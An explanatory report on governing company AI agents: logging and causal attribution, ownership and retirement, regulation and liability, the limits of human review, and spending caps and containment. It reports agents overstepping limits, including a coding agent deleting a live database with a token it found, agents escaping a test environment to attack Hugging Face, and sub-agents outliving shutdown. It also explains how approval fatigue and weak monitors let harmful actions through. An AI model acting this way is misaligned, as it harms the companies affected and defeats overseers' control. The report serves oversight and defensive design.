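Suppose the manufacturer discovers the wrong payment six weeks later. The supplier file shows that the supplier-records agent changed the account number, but the harness deletes its records after 30 days. The company can no longer tell whether the new number came from a fraudulent email, a misread invoice or a model hallucination. Each would need a different remedy.

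Reid and colleagues recommend logging each agent's actions, its messages to other agents, its intermediate results and the relevant context. They also recommend recording what an agent inferred from the information it received, so that an investigator can see where an invented detail first appeared. For the invoice workflow, a useful log would hold at least the following:

| Entry in the log | What an investigator can establish |
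|---|---|
| A job number that all the agents pass along | Which entries concern the same payment |
| The agent instance, model version and instructions | Which copy acted, and whether a recent update changed its behaviour |
| The text the model read and where it came from | Whether the account number came from an email, a file or neither |
| The tool call and its result | What the agent tried to do and what happened |
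| The agent's stated interpretation | Where a missing detail became an assumption |
| The person or standing rule behind the task | On whose behalf the agent acted |

The stated interpretation is the least reliable entry in the log, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what it then does. The log also collects a lot of confidential text, so the company has to restrict who can read it.

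Even with complete records, the decisive step can be hard to identify. In the Harmon case, where one firm's bank account ended up in another firm's file, the mailbox agent, the supplier-records agent and the clerk could each have prevented the wrong payments. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have prevented the failure, which here would be the mailbox agent's misreading. That rule is reasonable for naming a cause but a poor guide to repairs, since the company could block duplicate account numbers more easily than it could stop every misreading.

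Zhang and colleagues also tested whether language models could find the decisive step in failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Their best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time. Newer models probably do better, but the result counts against Reid and colleagues' view that better record-keeping is enough in such cases, because the models had the logs and still usually picked the wrong step.

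An investigator can test a suspected step by rerunning the job in a copy of the system with that step corrected. Models don't always give the same output, so one rerun proves little. If the right firm gets the money in 19 of 20 corrected runs but only 2 of 20 uncorrected ones, the step strongly affected the outcome. The test requires access to the same model and a copy of the supplier file from the day of the failure. Developers retire some leading models after only a year or two, according to *Agentic AI*, a guide by the Australian law firm Mallesons, so an old failure may be impossible to reproduce.

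Sometimes correcting any single step would not prevent a wrong payment. Suppose a supplier delivers parts worth €12,000 and overcharges in three small ways. The mailbox agent accepts a 2% fuel surcharge. A sub-agent reading the delivery note counts a part-filled crate as full, which overstates the quantity by 2%. The matching agent accepts a unit price 2% above the order. The agents' instructions allow each difference, but together the differences raise the payment to about €12,734, which is 6.1% too much. If company policy caps overpayments at 3%, correcting any one difference would still leave the payment over the limit, at about 4% too much.

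Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and conclude that investigators can attribute the harm only to the participating agents as a group. An error log would be empty, because no agent broke a rule. The log would have to include every tolerance the agents used, so that a simple program could add them up before the payment went out.

### Owners, reviews and retirement

Companies may not be able to find what caused a problem, so Reid and colleagues advise them to decide in advance who will be accountable, for example by giving each system an owner. The owner of the invoice workflow would then answer for the €734 overpayment, even though every agent followed its instructions.

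An owner can only look after agents the company knows about, so the company's first duty is to keep an inventory. Each entry should list the agent's purpose, owner, permissions, credentials, tools and supplier, and the other agents it exchanges work with. Without a record of those exchanges, the company could review all four invoice agents and never notice that a stranger's email can change where the payments agent sends money.

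Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) suggests in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that companies may need to tie an agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, but it doesn't say which is best. A department usually outlasts any one employee, but its members may each assume that someone else is watching the agent. A company could name one person and make that person's department responsible for finding a successor if they leave. The named person also needs the authority to stop the agent.

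The owner should review the agent whenever its task changes, even if its permissions stay the same. If the manufacturer asked the mailbox agent to sort job applications as well as invoices, the agent could use the same mailbox and much the same tools. But its mistakes could now keep an applicant from getting a job, and different laws would apply. A new model, a new tool or a new recipient for the agent's output is also a good reason for a review.

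When a project ends, the company should retire the project's agents. When an agent's owner leaves, the company should retire or at least pause the agent unless someone else has agreed to take it over. To retire an agent, an administrator has to turn off its triggers, stop its running instances, cancel its credentials and test that they no longer work, as Cline now does. Deleting the agent from a menu is not enough. The company should keep the logs, because a wrong payment may be discovered only later.

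Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that keep running after a company has stopped the agent that started them. They recommend that a shutdown order pass automatically to every sub-agent, and that each one have a time limit in case the order doesn't reach it.

There is little good evidence on how many companies do all this, and much of it comes from firms that sell the remedy. SailPoint, which sells identity management, surveyed 353 IT professionals for *AI agents* (2025). It found that 92% considered governing agents critical to security, but only 44% had policies for securing them. *The State of Non-Human Identity Security* (2024), a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 818 IT and security professionals, found that 20% had a formal process for cancelling programs' keys once those keys were no longer needed. Astrix, which sells security for such keys, commissioned that survey.

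Neither figure measures how many agents have a named owner. Companies may also not follow their written policies, so the share that keep a current inventory and retire old agents could be well below 44%. Sophos found that most organisations don't regularly audit service accounts, which suggests the same.

### Where a company's control ends

An inventory covers only a company's own agents, but those agents increasingly interact with agents that belong to others. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of governance by the rules that all the interacting agents share.

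| Tier | Who sets the rules | In the invoice workflow | What the manufacturer can do after a wrong payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | Its own four agents | Read every log, stop any agent and change any permission |
| Federated governance | Several organisations, by agreement or through a platform | A supplier's billing agent on a shared trading platform | Read its own logs and ask the supplier or platform for the rest |
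| Open environment | No common authority | An unknown agent that writes to the invoice mailbox | Stop its own agents, perhaps without learning who runs the other one |

Under federated governance, both companies may keep good logs and still be unable to reconstruct what happened. The supplier's agent might use "delivered" to mean that a lorry had left the factory, while the matching agent took it to mean that the parts had arrived. Each log would accurately record its own side. Reid and colleagues recommend linking the two records through shared identities for agents and a common log that neither side can alter unnoticed. Each company would cryptographically sign the entries for its own agents. The signature stops a company from later denying that it made an entry, though it doesn't prove that the entry is true.

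Mistakes also become harder to undo. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who mistakenly lets a procurement agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then lowers the limit to $10,000 partway through several days of negotiation. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. Inside one company, a manager could cancel the order. Here the seller may already have set stock aside, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period would help, but only the marketplace can introduce one.

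In an open environment, a company may have no one to raise a dispute with. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. A company that blocks a dishonest agent may meet it again under another name. Technical standards for verifying an agent's identity exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials, and nobody can force strangers to use them. Reid and colleagues therefore advise companies to treat every unknown agent as potentially hostile.

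They write that a company enters a tier by choosing where to deploy agents. But the manufacturer's mailbox accepts email from anyone, so its agents may already be dealing with strangers' agents.

### What Singapore and the European Union ask of companies

Singapore's IMDA published a framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*).

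IMDA recommends dividing responsibilities before deployment. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they may reach. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, while security teams set minimum protections and look for weaknesses. Employees who use agents follow the rules and report problems. This division is sensible, but it could leave each group responsible for only part of a failure, so the company also needs one owner for each agent.

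IMDA also asks companies to agree contracts with outside suppliers that set out responsibilities for security, performance guarantees and data protection. A supplier should offer a separate identity token for each agent and logs of each agent's tool calls. If the supplier doesn't, IMDA suggests choosing another one, building the agent in-house or giving the agent less sensitive work. A small company may have little power to change a large supplier's contract, but it can decide not to connect the agent to its bank account.

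The European Union has no separate law on agents. Two cybersecurity laws from 2022 apply to agents as they do to other software. The NIS2 directive takes effect through each member state's national law, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied directly to financial firms since January 2025. The AI Act applies to AI systems in general.

| Law | Who must comply | Duties that affect agents |
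|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including energy, health and some manufacturing | Control access, manage IT assets and supplier risks, and give early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Document IT assets, keep a register of contracts with technology suppliers, and report major incidents |
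| AI Act | Companies that provide or use AI systems | Depend on the use, with the heaviest duties for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment |

NIS2 and DORA both make senior management responsible for overseeing these measures. Under DORA, a bank that buys an agent from a supplier remains fully responsible for meeting its own obligations. These rules already require companies to document much of what an agent inventory would contain. A company that must document its IT assets has no obvious reason to leave out an agent that can edit its supplier file.

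Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that the European Parliament adopted changes to the AI Act in June 2026, and that the deadline for complying with its rules on most high-risk uses is now 2 December 2027, 16 months later than before. The Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline in *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

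An agent that only processes invoices probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but one that screens job applicants generally is. A company that uses a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A company that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on the much heavier duties of a provider, as Mills notes, including technical documentation and risk management. The manufacturer could take on these duties without writing any code, just by giving the mailbox agent job applications to sort.

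The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the delay has only given Brussels more time. For companies, the delay will probably also make it more expensive to add logs and oversight, because agents they deploy in 2026 may be deeply embedded in their work before the high-risk rules apply.

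### Liability when an agent goes wrong

Outside these special rules, liability depends on ordinary law. In law, an "agent" is a person or company with authority to act for another, the principal. A principal is generally not liable when an agent acts beyond the authority it has or appears to have. Employers are also not liable for some things employees do entirely for their own purposes.

Mallesons concludes that a company should assume it will be liable for whatever its AI agent does. The firm points out that an AI agent is an IT system, not an employee or an agent in the legal sense, so the same defences may not apply when it does something unexpected. This is cautious advice and not settled law, because Mallesons knew of no Australian case on the question.

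The advice rests partly on a Canadian case. Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers, and the airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument in 2024. The decision doesn't bind other courts, because it came from a small-claims tribunal, and it doesn't deal with software that makes payments, because the chatbot only answered questions. But its reasoning fits agents well, since the company chose to put the software in front of customers.

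Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent makes a contract. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that software had made on the Quoine exchange at about 250 times the market price. Quoine had reversed the trades, and the court held that it had no right to. The majority decided whether a mistake made the contracts invalid by looking at what the programmer had known, because the trading program followed fixed rules. This test works poorly for an agent that runs on a language model, because the agent might accept an absurd price after a long negotiation when neither its developer nor its owner had any idea that it would.

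A company can also be liable for negligence if it fails to take reasonable care. Mallesons expects courts to consider what safeguards the company had and how much human oversight there was, and warns that replacing a person with an agent without proper testing could itself be negligent. The logs and reviews that help a company find the cause of a failure would also help it show that it took care, but any record of warnings that nobody acted on would help the claimant.

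### California's suit against OpenAI

The most prominent legal test so far concerns a developer, not a company that uses agents. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of trouble in the preceding weeks and misled the public about its safeguards.

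No court has ruled on these allegations. According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. That may be true, but an industry-wide problem is arguably easier to foresee.

The state's case is about OpenAI's decisions to run the tests and how it supervised them, so the state does not need to establish which of about 700 agents took the decisive step. The state also rejects the idea that "rogue" systems acted on their own. If the court agrees, OpenAI will have to answer for the attack even if much of the causal chain remains unclear.

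California is suing OpenAI under general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances (interference with rights the community shares). According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged violations, and fine each of the two defendants $2,500 per violation. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the fines would total only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but for a company of OpenAI's size, the court's orders may matter more than the fines.

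A win for California would not show what a company owes when it buys an agent and connects it to its own systems. OpenAI built and tested the models, while the manufacturer controls its agents' permissions but not the model's training.

### Whether existing rules are enough

There is a good case that companies need no special law on responsibility for agents. They already answer for their software. Air Canada, for example, could not shift the blame to its chatbot. California found old laws that it could at least try to apply to a new kind of incident. Reid and colleagues also observe that the threat of dismissal or liability doesn't work on an agent, so keeping responsibility with the company gives it a reason to limit its agents.

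This approach works best when one company controls all the agents involved. If a manufacturer's agents overpay a supplier or send money to a fraudster, the manufacturer bears the first loss, and it doesn't matter legally whether the mailbox agent or the matching agent was more at fault. A law that made the agent responsible would be worse, because an agent has no money to pay compensation and its owner could shift the blame to it.

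The gaps are larger when the injured party is outside the company. Someone suing for negligence usually has to show that a particular company's failure caused the harm, and the evidence may be spread across several companies' logs. Reid and colleagues point to harms that result from many reasonable actions, with no decisive contributor for the victim to sue. If dozens of companies' purchasing agents reacted to the same price change and together bankrupted a small supplier, each company could truthfully say that its orders had made little difference.

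European law fills only part of this gap. A new product liability directive treats software as a product and lets people claim for injuries and some property damage without proving negligence. It covers products sold from 9 December 2026, but not a business's purely financial losses, such as a misdirected payment. The European Commission proposed a separate law in 2022 to make claims over harm from AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

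Existing rules therefore seem adequate for holding a company responsible for its own agents, but much less useful for dividing a loss between companies or finding the owner of an unknown agent. Requiring operators to keep compatible logs and identify their agents would probably help more than a new theory of liability. These requirements would do little in open environments unless most operators complied, and dishonest operators have strong reasons not to.

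Rules that hold a company responsible don't ensure that anyone inside it can control the agent. If the manufacturer named its finance manager as the owner of all four invoice agents, the manager would answer for 5,000 invoices a month, far too many for one person to read.

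## Why human review does not keep pace with agents

Two clerks could read all 5,000 invoices, which is too many for the finance manager alone. At two minutes each, the 250 invoices that arrive on a working day take a little over eight hours to read. The manufacturer might accept that much work for payments, but checking everything its agents do would take much longer, and some companies have hundreds of agents.

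### Approval, monitoring and audit

People can review an action before the agent takes it, while the agent is working, or afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend building all three into agents' work.

| Form of review | In the invoice workflow | What it can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | A clerk confirms a new bank account before the supplier file changes | The harmful action itself | The agent has to wait, and the clerk may approve without checking |
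| Monitoring during a task | The manager watches a payment run and can pause it | The remaining steps | The agent may finish before anyone reacts |
| Audit afterwards | An auditor compares payments with orders | Repeats of the error, and losses the company can still reverse | The first error has already happened |

Specialists make a similar division between people "in", "on" and "over" the loop. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person in the loop approves each decision, one on the loop monitors and handles exceptions, and one over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

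The best form of review depends on how soon an action becomes impossible to undo. Staff who find a bad transfer in an evening audit can still cancel it if it is scheduled for next week, but they can only stop a bad email by reviewing it before the agent sends it.

People may not monitor agents much, although monitoring looks like a good compromise. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who used coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Most never actively followed an agent's reasoning. They noticed trouble through signs such as an unusually long run, and put more effort into planning the task and reviewing the result. Their agents usually had small tasks that finished quickly, so there was often little to watch.

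### How many people full review would take

Suppose a company has 200 agents, and each takes 50 consequential actions a day, such as changing a record or writing to a customer. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each action for six hours a day can check 180, so the company needs 56 reviewers to check all 10,000 daily actions. If it doubles the number of agents, it needs twice as many reviewers.

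If the company sends only 2% of the actions to people, it has 200 decisions a day and needs two reviewers. Safety then depends on how well it chooses which actions to send. If 0.1% of all actions are harmful, there are ten a day. If the selection misses a tenth of them, one harmful action a day goes ahead without review. The reviewers still have to recognise the other nine among 191 harmless ones.

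### Why reviewers approve harmful actions

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the system did not flag. A clerk might accept a new bank account because an agent marked it as verified, or overlook an overpriced invoice because no agent flagged it.

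People may also leave errors uncorrected because fixing them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort.

Approval fatigue develops when people receive so many requests that they stop reading them closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

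Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than employees would be. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was making an automated alternative the default. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that were supposed to be obviously dangerous.

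At that catch rate, the two reviewers in the earlier example would stop about one of the nine harmful actions they see, and a total of nearly nine a day would go ahead. Having 56 equally inattentive people review all 10,000 actions would hardly help, because between eight and nine harmful actions would still get through.

Many users stop reviewing individual requests. According to earlier Anthropic figures reproduced by CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some are probably learning when to step in, not just giving up on review.

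Automatic approval can let agents damage files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of such damage. Weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make the consequences clear. For example, a request to run a set-up script may look routine, but approving it lets the agent run every command in it.

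### Approvals outside programming

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants used one of three permission systems:

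| Who decided what to ask about | Requests per person | Overreaching actions approved when asked | Overreaching actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the system asked about every action | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| An AI model | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| The participant, with rules set in advance | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

People who answered all 18 requests spent an average of 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per request. This is far less than the two minutes per request used in the capacity calculation.

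The participants who set their own rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and usually approved the action when asked. Participants felt in control under all three systems, so a company shouldn't judge its review process by asking reviewers how confident they are.

Not every approval was a mistake. Nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful. Excluding that action, the approval rate among participants who were asked about every action falls from 40% to 32%. Participants also had nothing real at stake, and the 67% covers only actions referred to them under their own rules.

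### How often skilled reviewers find a hidden fault

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

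Participants were often confident in their work even when they missed the fault, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 unsuccessful cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. The difference suggests that two minutes is too short for reviewing code, though it doesn't prove that slower checking would have found more faults, because some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. At ten minutes per decision, the company with 200 agents would need 278 reviewers to check every decision.

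A visible failure made people more careful only briefly, if at all. Participants fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when the faulty task came right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These groups are small, and overall participants did no better after a visible failure than before it.

More skilled programmers also fixed more of the hidden faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

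*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper applies Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation" to reviewers who stop doing the work themselves. As a system takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice, so they are least prepared when they have to step in.

There is limited evidence that people who supervise agents are already losing their skills. One student whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed complained of getting rusty at coding, but in their experiment people who often delegated work to agents found about as many faults as others did. A company whose clerks no longer match invoices by hand may not notice for years that they have lost the skill.

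### Seeing every step and missing the pattern

A careful, skilled reviewer can still approve a series of actions that each look reasonable but add up to a bad result. Suppose the manufacturer adds a forecasting agent and an ordering agent. The ordering agent buys 10% more steel than the forecast, as a safety margin. The forecasting agent treats last week's order as a sign of demand and raises its forecast to match. Each week's extra 10% looks sensible to the reviewer, but after eight weeks the order has more than doubled while sales haven't changed.

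Reid and colleagues call this problem oversight illegibility. The reasoning is spread over several agents, each with its own context, and no single record contains all of it. The forecasting agent's log shows a rise in orders, and the ordering agent's log shows a rise in the forecast. A reviewer has to read both logs together to see that each agent is reacting to the other.

They recommend giving reviewers a diagram of how information flows between agents and a short, standard summary of every handoff that lists the task, sender, recipient and relevant context. A company can test whether this works by asking reviewers to explain what happened in a finished job, what evidence the agents used and where someone could have intervened. For the steel orders, a chart of weekly purchases against sales would probably be more useful than either agent's reasoning.

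Clearer displays don't always improve judgement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors in a detailed list of its steps. A new display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

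### Sorting by risk and limiting reviewers' workload

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors advise companies to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to let people, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. The manufacturer might automatically pay an invoice that matches its order but require a clerk's approval for any new bank account.

A company also needs to know what its sorting misses. Checking a random sample of the remaining actions works poorly when harm is rare. In the earlier example, one of the 9,800 actions that no one reviews each day is harmful. An auditor who checked 50 of them a day would find a harmful one about once every 196 working days. Running known harmful examples through the sorting system would reveal its weaknesses much sooner.

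Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum workload for each reviewer, depending on the risk of the decisions. If requests exceed it, the company should add reviewers, slow the agents down or pause the less important ones. The fall in Anthropic's test after 50 requests suggests that 180 decisions a day is too many for one reviewer. With a daily limit of 50 each, the 200 decisions left after sorting would need four reviewers instead of two.

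Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to show how sending every action to a human reviewer can be less safe than sending only some. The simulated reviewer is perfect up to a fixed number of decisions, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 50 decisions, sending all 125 test actions to the reviewer let 39% of the dangerous ones through. Sending 72% of the actions let 22% of the dangerous ones through, because the reviewer was less tired. The result depends on an assumed rate of fatigue, so companies can't use it to decide what share of actions to review.

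### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A company can measure what its reviewers catch by adding known errors to their work, as Reid and colleagues recommend. The system must prevent a planted error from doing harm if a reviewer approves it. Anthropic did this by changing only the text its testers saw.

The company needs to plant enough errors to estimate a reviewer's catch rate reliably. A reviewer who catches 18 out of 20 scores 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The errors also have to resemble the ones agents make. A clerk may catch every planted invoice with an extra zero and still miss one where an agent confused two suppliers with similar names.

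Telling reviewers how they did may help. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice may explain some of that improvement.

Planted errors can reveal that reviewers are losing skill, but they give reviewers little practice at the work. Reid and colleagues suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers between jobs. Clerks at the manufacturer could match 20 invoices by hand each week without seeing the agent's answer.

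### AI systems as first reviewers

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode, the filter on Claude Code's actions, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The human testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their review as a second check would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

Earlier results on real mistakes were weaker. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the filter missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic has since improved the filter, but these results show that success against obviously dangerous commands doesn't guarantee success in harder cases.

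At the earlier rates, an AI reviewer in the company with 200 agents would block about eight of the ten harmful actions each day, along with 40 harmless ones. One person could check all 48 and spend more than seven minutes on each. About two harmful actions a day would still go ahead without anyone seeing them. The rates were measured on programming work, so a company would need to measure them again for its own work.

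Anthropic found that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, so auto mode may not have caused the whole difference. An AI reviewer can also share the agent's blind spots. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

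### A person in every decision, or fewer decisions

Companies have good reasons to want a person involved in every consequential decision. A clerk may know something that isn't in any record, for example that a supplier's factory has closed. Sorting rules can't anticipate every harmful action, and some harms can't be reversed. Requiring approval also lets a person stop an action and makes clear who authorized it.

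A person who spends eight seconds on a request provides little protection, yet the company may treat the approval as a real check. The reviewer may then take the blame for a mistake that the workload made almost inevitable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of every action "impossible by construction" when an agent works through a long task.

People can review an agent's work more carefully when they have fewer decisions to make. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Many of those rejections are probably about how to do the job rather than whether it is dangerous, but users are at least reading the plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that replace step-by-step requests with a single decision on a plan. This works only if the agent keeps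 to the plan, and some developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study assumed that it had. Software should therefore stop the agent when it tries to go beyond what the user approved.

Reviewers also need better information. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, recommends showing people an action's consequences and whether it can be undone. It also warns that repeated approval may just reflect fatigue and should not be treated as a lasting preference. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. For example, a clerk could type in the account number from an invoice before seeing the number the agent extracted.

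The case for asking people to make fewer decisions is stronger overall, provided that they still approve every action that could cause serious or irreversible harm. For the manufacturer, that includes changes to suppliers' bank accounts. If 2% of invoices include such a change, a clerk has five to check each day. At ten minutes each, including a phone call to the supplier, the checks take less than an hour. The clerk will still sometimes confirm a wrong account, and nobody will check the invoices that the system wrongly treats as routine.

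## How to limit the damage when an agent fails

A clerk will sometimes approve a wrong bank account, so the manufacturer also needs to limit how much money can go to that account and make the money easier to recover.

### Preventing, containing and undoing a failure

A phone call to the supplier can prevent a wrong payment. If the call does not expose a fraud, a cap on each transfer limits the loss. The company can also cancel a transfer before the bank sends it.

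To prevent a failure, a company has to anticipate it. A rule against duplicate account numbers would have stopped the Harmon error, but it wouldn't stop a forged invoice with a new account number. A cap on transfers limits the loss from both, and from failures that nobody has thought of. Such limits matter more for agents than for ordinary software. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors point out that an agent may respond differently to prompts that look identical, so even a thousand successful tests can't rule out a harmful action the next time.

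Jing and colleagues say that research on agents that run code or operate websites has also moved towards containment. They describe five boundaries where a fault can enter or spread: between the agent and its user, its tools, its actions, other agents, and the outside environment.

### Separate environments

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent also deleted the backups stored with the database, and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

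No attacker was involved when the agent deleted the database. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, gives its account of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). The agent was trying to fix something unrelated and treated the deletion as a reasonable step. It used an access token it had found on the user's computer. Railway already let customers keep test and live systems in separate environments, but this token gave access to everything in the customer's account.

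Separation protects other systems only if the agent's credentials don't work on them. A coding agent that can reach only a test copy can delete that copy and nothing else. The Australian agency and its partners also recommend putting high-risk agents in separate domains and preventing agents from changing logs.

The company has to pay for the test copy and keep it realistic, and someone has to move finished work to the live system. Some agents can't work in a test copy. The payments agent, for example, has to reach the real bank, so the manufacturer can block its access to the mailbox and the contracts but not to the money.

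A boundary can also fail. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got onto the internet partly through an unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI ran internally, according to a July notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI has since rearranged its networks so that one compromised workload can't reach the internet or internal networks by itself.

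### Limits on spending and speed

Suppose a company lets its payments agent send up to $10,000 per payment and 20 payments an hour. If a thief takes control of the agent, the most the agent can send is the cap per payment times the number of payments per hour times the number of hours until someone stops it. That comes to $400,000 in two hours and $2.4 million in twelve.

Respondents to the Palo Alto Networks survey said disconnected identity tools add an average of 12 hours to each identity-related incident, which is a realistic figure to plan for. The whole response would take longer. However, the figure covers all identity incidents, not just those involving agents, and Palo Alto Networks sells a combined system as the remedy.

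| Cap per payment | Stopped after 12 hours | Stopped after 2 hours | Stopped after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $2,400,000 | $400,000 | $50,000 |
| $2,000 | $480,000 | $80,000 | $10,000 |

Lowering the cap to $2,000 cuts the maximum loss to a fifth, and stopping the agent after 15 minutes instead of 12 hours cuts it to a forty-eighth. The actual loss may be smaller than the maximum, because a fraudster who has changed one supplier's account number receives only that supplier's payments, and the company may be able to cancel some transfers.

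A limit on the daily total doesn't depend on how quickly anyone reacts. With a daily limit of $50,000, the agent could send at most $50,000 in those twelve hours, or $100,000 if they ran past midnight. The bank or a gateway has to apply the limit to all the agent's instances together. If ten instances each had their own hourly allowance, they could send $24 million in twelve hours.

Limits also slow down legitimate work. At 20 payments an hour, the agent would need twelve and a half hours to pay the 250 invoices that the manufacturer receives each working day. If a fifth of those invoices exceeded the cap, clerks would have to approve 50 payments, which would take more than eight hours at ten minutes each.

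A company can limit how many records an agent reads each hour, since spending caps don't protect data. An agent that can open 50 customer records an hour could expose 600 in twelve hours instead of the whole database. Even this may be too many, because in the fastest intrusions that Palo Alto Networks cites, data was leaving the company within 72 minutes.

### Automatic halts

Software is usually the quickest way to stop an agent. The Australian guidance recommends monitoring that pauses an agent or restricts its permissions when it behaves unusually. For example, the gateway in front of the bank could stop all payments after the third one in an hour to a recently changed account. With a cap of $10,000 per payment, a thief who used such accounts could take $30,000 before the payments stopped.

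A thief could avoid triggering the halt by making only two payments an hour, which would add up to $240,000 in twelve hours. The company therefore needs a daily limit as well.

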